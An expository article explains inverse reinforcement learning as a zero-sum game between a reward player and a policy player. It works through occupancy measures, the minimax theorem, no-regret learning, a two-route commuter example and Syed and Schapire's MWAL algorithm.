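# Inverse reinforcement learning as a zero-sum game between a reward player and a policy player

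## Rewards, demonstrations and two-player games: the background

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down such a function. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different considerations. Recordings of good drivers are easier to get. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from such recordings, called demonstrations, and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour in them. Whoever produced the demonstrations is called the expert, and the program that tries to match them is called the learner.

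Many algorithms for this problem are set up as a game between two players. One player picks the reward function under which the expert most outperforms the learner, and the other improves the learner's behaviour under that reward. The payoff is the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's. The theory draws on reinforcement learning and the study of zero-sum games.

### Decision processes, policies and value

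A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in an episode. The value of a policy under a reward function f is the expected total reward over an episode:

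J(π, f) = E[ f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the expectation is over the episodes that π generates. Textbooks often write J(π), omitting the reward because it is fixed. The reward changes in the inverse problem, so Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, keep f in the notation. Other papers use infinitely long episodes and multiply the reward at each later step by a further factor γ, the discount rate, which is between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite.

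A small example shows what goes into a value. A machine is either working or broken, and an episode has three steps. The operator can run a working machine or leave it idle, and can repair a broken one or wait. Running the machine breaks it half the time, and a repair always succeeds. Suppose the machine starts out working, and the operator always runs it when it works and repairs it when it is broken. At the second step it works with probability 1/2. At the third step it works with probability 3/4, because a quarter of episodes have had no breakdown and half have had a repair. The operator runs the machine 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 times per episode on average, and repairs it 0.75 times.

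These expected counts are the policy's occupancy measure, ρ_π(s, a), which records how often π takes action a in state s. If a run earns 4 and a repair costs 2, the value is 2.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = 7.5. The general formula is the same sum over all state-action pairs:

J(π, f) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · f(s, a)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as splitting value into two stages. The first, from policy to occupancy measure, does not involve the reward, and the second is linear in the reward. If the price of a repair rises to 6, we can therefore compute the new value, 2.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, without running the machine again. Similarly, the difference in value between two policies is the difference between their occupancy measures, multiplied by the reward and summed.

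*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a discounted occupancy measure and relies on the fact that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that this policy takes action a in s. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon work with costs, which an agent minimises, but the formulas here use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

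### The inverse problem and its many answers

Now suppose the reward is unknown. An observer watches the expert and wants to find a reward function under which the expert is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. Ng and Russell were the first to state this problem formally, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, where many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

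The simplest case is a constant reward, f(s, a) = c for every state and action. The agent takes one action per step, so the occupancy measure always sums to T and every policy has the value cT. With c = 1 and T = 3, an operator who repairs the machine promptly and one who never touches it both score 3. Swamy, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* that every policy, including the expert's, is optimal under this reward. An algorithm that looks only for a reward under which the expert is optimal could therefore return a constant.

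Constants are only the start, since doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the candidates with a family of linear inequalities. A reward f qualifies if

Σ (ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ(s, a)) · f(s, a) ≥ 0

for every occupancy measure ρ that some policy can produce. A constant reward meets each of these conditions with exact equality. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver with no other constraints may return such a reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

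More demonstrations of the same kind do not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this point back to Russell in 1998 and note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, although demonstrations from several sufficiently different environments can narrow the candidates. Assuming an imperfect expert does not help either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) reports that the reward is not unique under any of three standard models of behaviour, one in which the expert is exactly optimal and two in which better actions are only more likely. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, and choosing among the candidates requires a criterion beyond the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse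 ones.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's goal. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues note that economists and cognitive scientists often want to study the reward itself, while machine learning researchers more commonly want to imitate the expert or predict what the expert will do. Skalse and Abate argue that for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner. The preferences do have to be correct if the goal is to understand someone's motives. For example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, may never recover that reward, but its policy still performs close to the expert's when measured by it.

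Imitation is also possible without a reward function. Behavioural cloning, which *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits to Pomerleau (1991), treats the expert's recorded state-action pairs as labelled examples and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. The usual version chooses π to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. The method requires no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the learner can interact with the environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift as a primary obstacle to trustworthy use of behavioural cloning. Covariate shift occurs when the learner's own actions take it into states that the recordings do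 not cover, where its errors can compound.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of numbers describes the game. In an example from Kandasamy's *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, the row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses C or D, and each entry in the table is the amount the column player pays the row player.

| | C | D |
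|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 5 | 1 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the opponent. Against C, the row player's best response is B, for a payoff of 5. The column player's best response to B is D, which cuts the payoff to 1. The row player then does better with A, the column player goes back to C, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of single choices is stable.

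The order of moves also matters. If the row player commits first, it can secure only 1, by choosing B. If the column player commits first, its safest choice is D, and the row player gets 2. *Minimax via No Regret I* (Wu, Li and Man, 2025) includes a theorem called "Everybody Wants to Go Second", which states that moving second is never worse in a zero-sum game.

Randomising removes the advantage. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices. Suppose the row player chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 against C and 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 against D, so the column player's choice makes no difference. If the column player chooses C with probability 1/6 and D with probability 5/6, the row player gets 5/3 from either row. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing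 strategy alone.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution of this sort. Write x and y for the mixed strategies of the row and column players, and U(x, y) for the expected payoff to the row player. The minimax theorem is then

max_x min_y U(x, y) = min_y max_x U(x, y)

The row player commits first on the left side, and the column player commits first on the right. Because the two sides are equal, a player can announce an optimal mixed strategy in advance without doing worse, as long as the opponent does not see the result of the random draw. Later versions of the theorem cover games with infinitely many strategies under certain conditions. For example, it is enough for the payoff to be linear in each player's choice and for both strategy sets to be convex, closed and bounded. Value meets the linearity condition because it is linear in the reward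 and in the occupancy measure, though it is not linear in the policy's action probabilities.

### Learning to play: no-regret players

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a way to reach it. One way is to have players who adapt play the game repeatedly. Procaccia (2026) measures such a player's performance by average regret, the player's average loss per round minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. In a three-round example, the player's losses are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, an average of 0.6. Choosing the first option every round would have given losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.3, so the average regret is 0.3. A no-regret player is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. This standard is fairly modest because it compares the player with the best fixed choice rather than the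 best sequence of choices.

Simple methods meet it. In one, the player gives each option a weight and picks options at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, the player shrinks each weight according to the loss that option caused or would have caused. With n options, N rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 2√(ln n / N), which is less than 0.02 for two options and 10,000 rounds. The choice must be random because an opponent who could predict it could assign a loss of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the other. The player would then lose 1 in every round, while always picking the better of the two options would have led to at most half the total loss.

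No-regret play also leads to equilibrium, and Wu and colleagues use this to prove von Neumann's theorem. Suppose the column player is a no-regret player and the row player gives a best response in every round. The row player's average payoff is then at least min_y max_x U, because no column strategy can keep the payoff of a best response below that value. This average is also at most max_x min_y U plus the column player's average regret, which goes to zero over time, so min_y max_x U is at most max_x min_y U. It is also at least max_x min_y U, because committing first never helps, so the two are equal.

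The players' average strategies over all the rounds form an approximate equilibrium. Swamy, Wang and colleagues note that two no-regret players facing each other also reach one. The averaging matters because the strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling, much as the best responses do in Kandasamy's table.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used a two-player game to train a neural network to produce realistic data, such as images. This network, the generator G, turns random noise z into a sample G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, takes a sample x and outputs the probability that it is real rather than generated. The training objective is min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], with the first average over real data and the second over noise. The discriminator is trained to increase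 this quantity, which moves its outputs towards 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones, and the generator is trained to decrease it. Training alternates between one or more gradient steps for the discriminator and one for the generator, whose gradient passes back through the discriminator and the sample to the generator's weights. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the probability densities of real and generated samples. If both networks are flexible enough, these densities are equal at the solution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the poor generated samples with near certainty, which leaves the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Kandasamy presents a variant,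 the Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each sample a score instead of a probability, and the payoff is the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated ones.

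## The game on a two-route example

The generator and discriminator of a GAN have counterparts in inverse reinforcement learning, where the game is several years older. A policy player chooses the learner's policy π. A reward player chooses a reward function f from a fixed set of candidates F, called the reward class. The game is

min_π max_{f ∈ F} J(expert, f) − J(π, f)

This payoff is the value gap. Syed and Schapire put the problem in this zero-sum form in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues showed in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) that a large family of imitation algorithms fits this form or a close variant. Some of these papers subtract in the other order or have the reward player minimise, but every formula below uses the order above.

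The expert is a commuter who crosses a river every morning, taking a bridge on 70% of days and a tunnel on the other 30%. An episode is one crossing, so the learner's policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the bridge. The reward is w_B for the bridge and w_T for the tunnel. The reward player may choose any weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1, the same restriction that Syed and Schapire use.

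The expert's value is 0.7·w_B + 0.3·w_T and the learner's is p·w_B + (1 − p)·w_T. Subtracting gives

gap = (0.7 − p) · (w_B − w_T)

If the learner takes the bridge too rarely, the reward player does best with w_B = 1, for a gap of 0.7 − p. If the learner takes it too often, the best choice is w_T = 1, for a gap of p − 0.7. The largest gap is therefore |0.7 − p|, which is zero only when the learner copies the expert's 70/30 split. When both players make all-or-nothing choices, the payoffs are:

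| | Reward on the bridge (w_B = 1) | Reward on the tunnel (w_T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner takes the bridge** | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Learner takes the tunnel** | 0.7 | −0.7 |

### Why the reward player maximises the gap

The learner is scored with the reward under which it falls furthest behind the expert, to guard against the true reward, which nobody knows. If the true reward r belongs to the reward class, the learner's true shortfall, J(expert, r) − J(π, r), is one of the gaps available to the reward player, so it cannot exceed the largest gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses this bound to control performance under any test reward in the class.

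A learner that splits its crossings evenly has a largest gap of 0.2. If the commuter's true weights are 0.8 for the bridge and 0.2 for the tunnel, the learner's shortfall is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If they are 0.3 and 0.7, the shortfall is −0.08, so the learner does better than the commuter. No permitted weights give a shortfall above 0.2. A learner that reduces the largest gap to 0.01 falls short of the commuter by at most 0.01 under the true reward, even without identifying that reward. If the reward player minimised the gap instead, it would choose w_T = 1 against the even split. The resulting gap of −0.2 would not limit how badly the learner might do under other weights.

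The bound fails if the true reward lies outside the class. If the commuter also cares about speed, a learner can match the 70/30 split exactly, drive recklessly and still have a gap of zero. The designer therefore has to know which criteria might matter, but not how to weigh them, such as how many inches of clearance an earlier arrival is worth. Swamy, Wang and colleagues argue that listing the criteria is often much easier than weighing them. For a self-driving car, their list includes the distance to the nearest car, the distance to the centre of the lane and the speed relative to the limit.

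In practice, the learner also has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. If eight of ten recorded crossings happen to be by bridge, a learner that matches the recordings has p = 0.8 and a true largest gap of 0.1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the learner solves the game on recordings, its shortfall is at most twice the largest error, over all rewards in the class, that sampling causes in the estimate of the expert's value. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, this error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of recordings.

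Subtracting the learner's value also deals with the degenerate constant reward described earlier. If the payoff were J(expert, f) alone and each weight could be anything from 0 to 1, the reward player would choose w_B = w_T = 1, which gives the expert the highest possible score. Swamy, Wang and colleagues make this point about their version of the game. With the learner's value subtracted, a constant reward has a gap of zero, because both drivers cross once a day. Any reward that scores the expert above the learner does better.

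The weights must sum to 1, which rules out w_B = w_T = 1, but a payoff that omitted the learner's value would still lead to the wrong policy. The commuter prefers the bridge, so the reward player would set w_B = 1 and keep it there. The learner would then take the bridge every day, which is more often than the commuter does, and the payoff would not reflect this excess.

A third way to understand the payoff is through occupancy measures:

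J(expert, f) − J(π, f) = Σ f(s, a) · (ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a))

To increase this sum, the reward player adds reward where the expert goes more often than the learner and removes it where the learner goes more often. Against a learner with p = 0.9, the expert's visit frequency minus the learner's is −0.2 for the bridge and +0.2 for the tunnel, so the reward player shifts reward to the tunnel even though the commuter usually takes the bridge. This difference is the derivative of the payoff with respect to f(s, a), so in a small problem the reward player can find its direction of improvement by counting visits.

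### Why the rewards need a limit

Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the gap by ten but does not change the ranking of policies. If the reward class contained every multiple of each of its members, the reward player could make any positive gap arbitrarily large, and the inner maximum would not exist.

One remedy is to bound the class of rewards. Syed and Schapire require the weights to sum to 1, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) keep every reward between −1 and 1, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the length of the weight vector. The choice of bound sets the scale of the gap. If w_B and w_T could each range from −1 to 1, the largest gap in the two-route game would be 2·|0.7 − p|, twice the earlier figure for the same behaviour. A gap of 0.2 therefore means little unless we know which rewards the reward player could choose.

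The other remedy is to penalise large rewards. It lets v = w_B − w_T be any number but subtracts v²/(2η) from the payoff, where η is a positive constant. The reward player then maximises (0.7 − p)·v − v²/(2η) by choosing v = η·(0.7 − p). The reward is now proportional to the difference between the expert's and the learner's behaviour, and shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the expert.

Most of the theory also assumes that the class is convex, so the average of two permitted rewards is also permitted. The minimax theorem and the argument about averages below both rely on this. Many papers also assume that if f is in the class, −f is too. The largest gap is then the same whether a paper subtracts the learner's return from the expert's or the reverse.

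### How reinforcement learning closes the loop

The reward player can expose a difference between expert and learner, but only the policy player can remove it. The expert's value does not depend on π, so once f is fixed, minimising the gap is the same as maximising J(π, f). This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the policy player can use any method for solving such problems as its step.

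*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward to distinguish the expert from the learner, and the inner loop runs reinforcement learning on that reward. The next reward update uses the trajectories that the new policy produces in the environment. Suppose the learner splits its crossings evenly and the reward player sets w_B = 1. Reinforcement learning on this reward produces a policy that always takes the bridge. In 100 new crossings, the learner takes the bridge every time, while the commuter takes it 70 times in 100. The learner now scores higher than the commuter under this reward, so the reward player must choose a different one.

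The same recordings of the expert can be rescored under every new reward, so estimating J(expert, f) requires no further demonstrations. Estimating the learner's half of the gap requires new trajectories whenever the policy changes, because the policy affects which states the learner visits.

With one decision per episode, the policy player only has to compare two weights. When actions have delayed effects, it has to search for a good policy. If the turning for the bridge comes three junctions before the river, a reward for crossing the bridge gives no direct credit for taking the turning. The policy player has to find out through reinforcement learning that the turning leads to the reward, and has to do this again each time the reward changes.

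### Answering the last move

Suppose each player best-responds to the other's most recent choice. The learner starts on the bridge. The reward player answers with w_T = 1, for a gap of 0.3, and the learner switches to the tunnel. The reward player answers with w_B = 1, for a gap of 0.7, and the learner goes back to the bridge. This cycle repeats, so the learner spends half its days on each route. The largest gap for this 50/50 policy is 0.2, and more rounds don't reduce it.

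Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early warning of this failure in his Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. The post compares Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm with his own proposal for training an AI to imitate people, in which a classifier tries to tell the human from the learner. He noted that if the classifier trains only on the learner's current strategy, the two could cycle indefinitely, with the classifier losing at every turn. "Responding to your opponent's last move is not a good idea in general," he wrote. He recommended training against all the strategies so far, with equal weight, and adding a regulariser that favours less predictable play. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already takes earlier strategies into account, because each new reward has to separate the expert from every policy found up to that point.

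### Answering the average

Suppose the reward player now responds to the average of all past policies, while the learner still responds to the latest reward. The learner again starts on the bridge.

| Round | Learner's route | Bridge share so far | Largest gap of the average | Next reward goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridge | 1 | 0.300 | tunnel |
| 2 | tunnel | 1/2 | 0.200 | bridge |
| 3 | bridge | 2/3 | 0.033 | bridge |
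| 4 | bridge | 3/4 | 0.050 | tunnel |
| 5 | tunnel | 3/5 | 0.100 | bridge |
| 6 | bridge | 2/3 | 0.033 | bridge |
| 7 | bridge | 5/7 | 0.014 | tunnel |
| 8 | tunnel | 5/8 | 0.075 | bridge |
| 9 | bridge | 2/3 | 0.033 | bridge |
| 10 | bridge | 7/10 | 0 | either |

In round ten, the average reaches the expert's share, 7/10. The eleventh crossing must move it off that value, but the average stays close to it. Let d be the number of bridge crossings so far minus 0.7 times the number of rounds. When d is positive, the learner's next crossing is by tunnel and d falls by 0.7. When d is negative, the next crossing is by bridge and d rises by 0.3. So d stays between −0.7 and 0.3, and after n rounds the largest gap of the average policy is at most 0.7/n.

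The average policy here is what Syed and Schapire call a mixed policy. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one of its past policies at random and follows it to the end, so the mixed policy's occupancy measure is the average of theirs. With a single decision per episode, this is the same as averaging the action probabilities. In longer episodes the two generally differ, and the learner has to average the occupancy measures because value is linear in them.

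None of the ten policies in the table copies the commuter well. "Always take the bridge" has a largest gap of 0.3, and "always take the tunnel" 0.7. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must meet their guarantee for the mixture, since the members of a mixture can't all fall below its average. Which policy does so depends on the true reward. In the two-route game, it is "always take the bridge" if the commuter values the bridge more and "always take the tunnel" if the commuter values the tunnel more, so a learner that doesn't know the reward is safer with the mixture.

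### The reward at equilibrium

In equilibrium, the policy player chooses p = 0.7, which makes the gap zero for every reward, so the reward player gains nothing by switching. If w_B were larger than w_T, the policy player could take the bridge every day and outscore the expert, making the gap negative. If w_T were larger, taking the tunnel every day would have the same effect. The reward player must therefore choose w_B = w_T = 0.5, so that the policy player also gains nothing by switching.

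This reward is constant, so every policy scores 0.5 under it. Someone who discards the learner's policies and runs reinforcement learning from scratch on the final reward might get back the 70/30 split, but might equally get a learner that always takes the tunnel, with a largest gap of 0.7. A constant reward was useless to the reward player as long as some other reward had a positive gap, but at equilibrium no reward has one, so a constant reward does as well as any other.

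No reward can make the 70/30 split the only optimal policy. Syed and Schapire use the well-known fact that every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so under any reward some policy that never randomises is at least as good as the split. More generally, if an optimal expert sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, the two actions must be equally good under the reward. A commuter who always took the bridge would be easier to reproduce. The equilibrium rewards would then be all those with w_B at least as large as w_T, and each of them, except the tie at 0.5, would make always taking the bridge the only optimal policy.

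The final reward solves the inverse problem as Ng and Russell posed it, because at equilibrium no policy can outscore the expert under f. But in this example only the policy, built up over many rounds against changing rewards, contains the information about the 70/30 split. One way to get the split from a reward alone is to add an entropy bonus, which breaks the tie between policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that each reward then has a unique optimal policy.

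### Why averaging no-regret play works

The rule in the table, which picks whatever would have done best against the past rounds, is called follow the leader. It succeeded with two routes, but even here it is not a no-regret rule. In the long run, the reward is on the bridge in 70% of rounds and the learner responds by taking the bridge, for a payoff of −0.3. In the other 30%, both are on the tunnel, for a payoff of −0.7. The reward player averages −0.42 per round but would have scored 0 every round by keeping the weights equal, so its average regret stays at about 0.42. Its rewards don't average to the equilibrium either. Their mean is w_B = 0.7, and a learner responding to that reward would take the bridge every day.

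Wu, Bagnell and Swamy (2025), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning*, attribute the problem to instability. Follow the leader switches its choice too easily, which an opponent can exploit. Lecture notes from MIT give an example in which the player picks a number θ between −1 and 1, the same range as w_B − w_T in the two-route game. The loss is 0.5θ in the first round and then alternates between −θ and θ. Follow the leader starts at 0 and loses 1 in every later round, while a player who stayed at 0 would lose nothing.

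Adding a regulariser, a penalty on extreme choices, removes the instability. The reward player now chooses v = w_B − w_T to maximise S·v − v²/(2η), where S is the sum of 0.7 − p over all past rounds. The solution is v = η·S, cut off at −1 and 1. With η = 0.1, the first bridge crossing gives v = −0.03, so the weights are 0.485 for the bridge and 0.515 for the tunnel. The learner therefore takes the tunnel next, after which S is 0.4 and the weights become 0.52 and 0.48. The learner makes the same sequence of crossings as in the table, because v always has the same sign as under follow the leader. But the weights never move more than 0.035 from 0.5, and the reward player never loses more than 0.021 in a round.

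This rule is called follow the regularised leader. With this penalty it is gradient ascent, so v moves by η·(0.7 − p) after each round. Wu (2025) proves in *Follow the Regularized Leader (cont.)* that with a suitable penalty the total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret goes to zero. Multiplicative weights, the weight-shrinking method introduced earlier, is the same rule with a different penalty.

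The guarantee for averages takes only a few lines. Write U(π, f) for the gap. Over N rounds the players choose π₁, …, π_N and f₁, …, f_N, with an average payoff of A. Let ε_f and ε_π be the average regrets of the reward player and the policy player. By the definition of regret, every fixed reward f and every fixed policy π satisfy

(1/N) Σ U(π_i, f) ≤ A + ε_f

(1/N) Σ U(π, f_i) ≥ A − ε_π

The gap is linear in the occupancy measure and in the reward. The left sides are therefore U(π̄, f) and U(π, f̄), where π̄ is the mixture of past policies and f̄ is the average of past rewards. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

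U(π̄, f) − U(π, f̄) ≤ ε_f + ε_π

Now let π be the expert's own policy, assuming the learner could in principle play it. The expert has no gap with itself, so U(π, f̄) = 0. The gap of the average policy is therefore at most ε_f + ε_π under every reward in the class, and this bound goes to zero if both players have no regret. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) credits the general theorem, for any finite zero-sum game, to Freund and Schapire in 1999. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the reward player's average reward is likewise within ε_f + ε_π of the best achievable.

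### Dual and primal schedules

A player who gives a best response to the opponent's current choice has no positive regret, because no fixed choice could have done better in any round. It is therefore enough for one player to be no-regret if the other gives best responses. *Of Moments and Matching* distinguishes two schedules by which player gives the best responses.

In the dual schedule, the reward player is the no-regret player and the policy player gives best responses. The version in Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues' 2023 paper repeats two steps:

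1. Choose the reward with the largest gap between the expert and the average of all policies so far, with a regulariser to keep the choice stable.
2. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for that reward and add the resulting policy to the collection.

The regularised two-route game above is a dual example because the reward changes slowly while the policy changes abruptly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues class most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as dual, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They list Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal, but it is dual by their own definition because it adjusts its reward weights with a no-regret rule and computes a near-optimal policy in every round.

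The primal schedule swaps the roles. The reward player finds the reward that maximises the gap for the current policy, and the policy player changes only gradually, by a no-regret rule. In the two-route game, suppose the learner starts at p = 0.5 and moves p by 0.08 towards whichever route has the reward. The reward stays on the bridge while p goes from 0.50 to 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. The reward then jumps to the tunnel, p drops back to 0.66, and p alternates between 0.66 and 0.74 after that. These two values average 0.70, and the largest gap for either one is only 0.04. A smaller step would reduce this gap. Because the policy moves slowly, the learner's latest policy is a fair copy of the expert even without averaging.

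That difference matters when someone wants to deploy a single policy. According to the 2021 paper, the policies in a dual schedule without regularisation tend to shift rapidly as the reward changes. Their average is close to equilibrium, but hundreds of policies can be inconvenient to store and run. The paper therefore adds an entropy bonus to the policy player's step, which allows one policy to be extracted. The 2023 paper also trains with an entropy bonus and returns the policy with the lowest validation error. Without the bonus, the best single policy from the dual two-route game would be "always take the bridge", with its gap of 0.3.

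The schedules also differ in what they require of the reinforcement learning method. The reward player can achieve no-regret play with simple gradient steps, because the gap is linear in the reward. The policy player's task is harder. One option that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe is to find a nearly optimal policy for each new reward, which requires a complete reinforcement learning run in every round. The alternative is to make small policy updates while the reward keeps changing. They cite guarantees for such updates in problems with finitely many states and actions and in those with a certain linear structure. If both players' total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the remaining error shrinks as one over that square root, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

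Practical algorithms often update both players in small steps. Swamy, Wang and colleagues describe the primal schedule as pairing a policy gradient step, which moves the policy slightly towards higher reward, with a gradient step on the reward. They give generative adversarial imitation learning as the popular example.

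## The 2007 driving game of Syed and Schapire

Syed and Schapire designed their game to overcome a limitation of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 projection algorithm. That algorithm learns to do about as well as the expert, so it does badly when the expert does. In the 2007 game, a learner can sometimes outperform the expert without knowing the true reward.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng describe each state by k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that may be positive or negative and whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are its expected discounted totals of each feature. Its value is then

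J(π, f) = w · μ(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore looks for a mixture of policies whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, μ_E. It starts with any policy and keeps a running point μ̄, which begins at that policy's feature expectations. Each round has three steps:

1. Set the reward weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, so that features the expert collects more of get positive weight.
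2. Find the best policy for this reward and compute its feature expectations.
3. Move μ̄ towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point on the line that is nearest to μ_E.

In the two-route game, the features count crossings by bridge and by tunnel, so μ_E = (0.7, 0.3). If the learner starts on the bridge, μ̄ is (1, 0) and the weights are −0.3 and 0.3. The best policy for this reward takes the tunnel, with feature expectations (0, 1). The point nearest μ_E on the line between the two policies' feature expectations is μ_E itself, a mixture of 70% bridge and 30% tunnel, so one round is enough.

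Larger problems take more rounds. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed that the algorithm is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method from 1956, which minimises a convex function by solving a series of linear problems. Here the function is the distance to the expert's feature expectations, and each linear problem is a reinforcement learning problem.

If the final distance is at most ε, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under every permitted reward. Syed and Schapire point out that this also prevents the learner from doing much better than the expert.

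In Abbeel and Ng's own driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The reward behind the policy learned from the nasty demonstration gave collisions a weight of +0.234. The collision feature averaged 0.133 for the learner and 0.117 for the human driver. For the careful style, the weight on collisions was −0.077 and the learner hardly ever crashed. The algorithm had no prior information about whether collisions were good or bad, so the sign of the weight came from the demonstration.

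### A game the learner can win

Syed and Schapire put that information into the reward class. Their features range from −1 to 1, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, as in the two-route game. The designer has to define each feature so that higher values are better, for instance by giving a state without a collision a higher value than a state with one.

Syed and Schapire write the game as a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. Each entry is the policy's expected total of that feature minus the expert's. A choice of reward weights is a mixed strategy over the rows, and a mixture of policies is a mixed strategy over the columns. The matrix is usually too large to write out, since a decision process with just 100 states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, deterministic policies.

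The entries subtract the expert's total from the learner's, so the value of the game, v*, is the equilibrium value gap with its sign reversed:

v* = max_ψ min_w [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

where ψ is a mixture of policies. This number is never negative. By the minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the reward player commits first. Once the weights are fixed, some deterministic policy is optimal for them, and it scores at least as much as the expert.

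The value v* can also be positive. In the first example, suppose the expert runs the machine whenever it works but never repairs it. The features are the number of steps spent running and minus the number of steps spent broken. Over three steps, the expert averages 1.75 steps running and 1.25 broken, while an operator who always repairs the machine averages 2.25 and 0.75. The operator who repairs is better by 0.5 on both features, and so beats the expert by 0.5 under any permitted weights. No policy averages more than 2.25 steps running, so v* is exactly 0.5. In the two-route game, v* is 0 because each extra bridge crossing means one fewer by tunnel.

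### The algorithm line by line

Syed and Schapire call their method MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. The numbers below follow the lines of the printed algorithm.

1. Take a decision process without a reward, and estimate the expert's feature expectations from m recordings.
2. For a planned T rounds, set β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
3. Define the score of feature i as G(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2) / 4, where μ is the learner's feature expectations. The score lies between 0 and 1, and is 1/2 when the learner matches the expert.
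4. Give every feature a weight of 1.
5. Repeat lines 6 to 9 for T rounds.
6. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
7. Find a nearly optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features in state s.
8. Estimate that policy's feature expectations.
9. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power G(i).
10. End the loop.
11. Return the mixture that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

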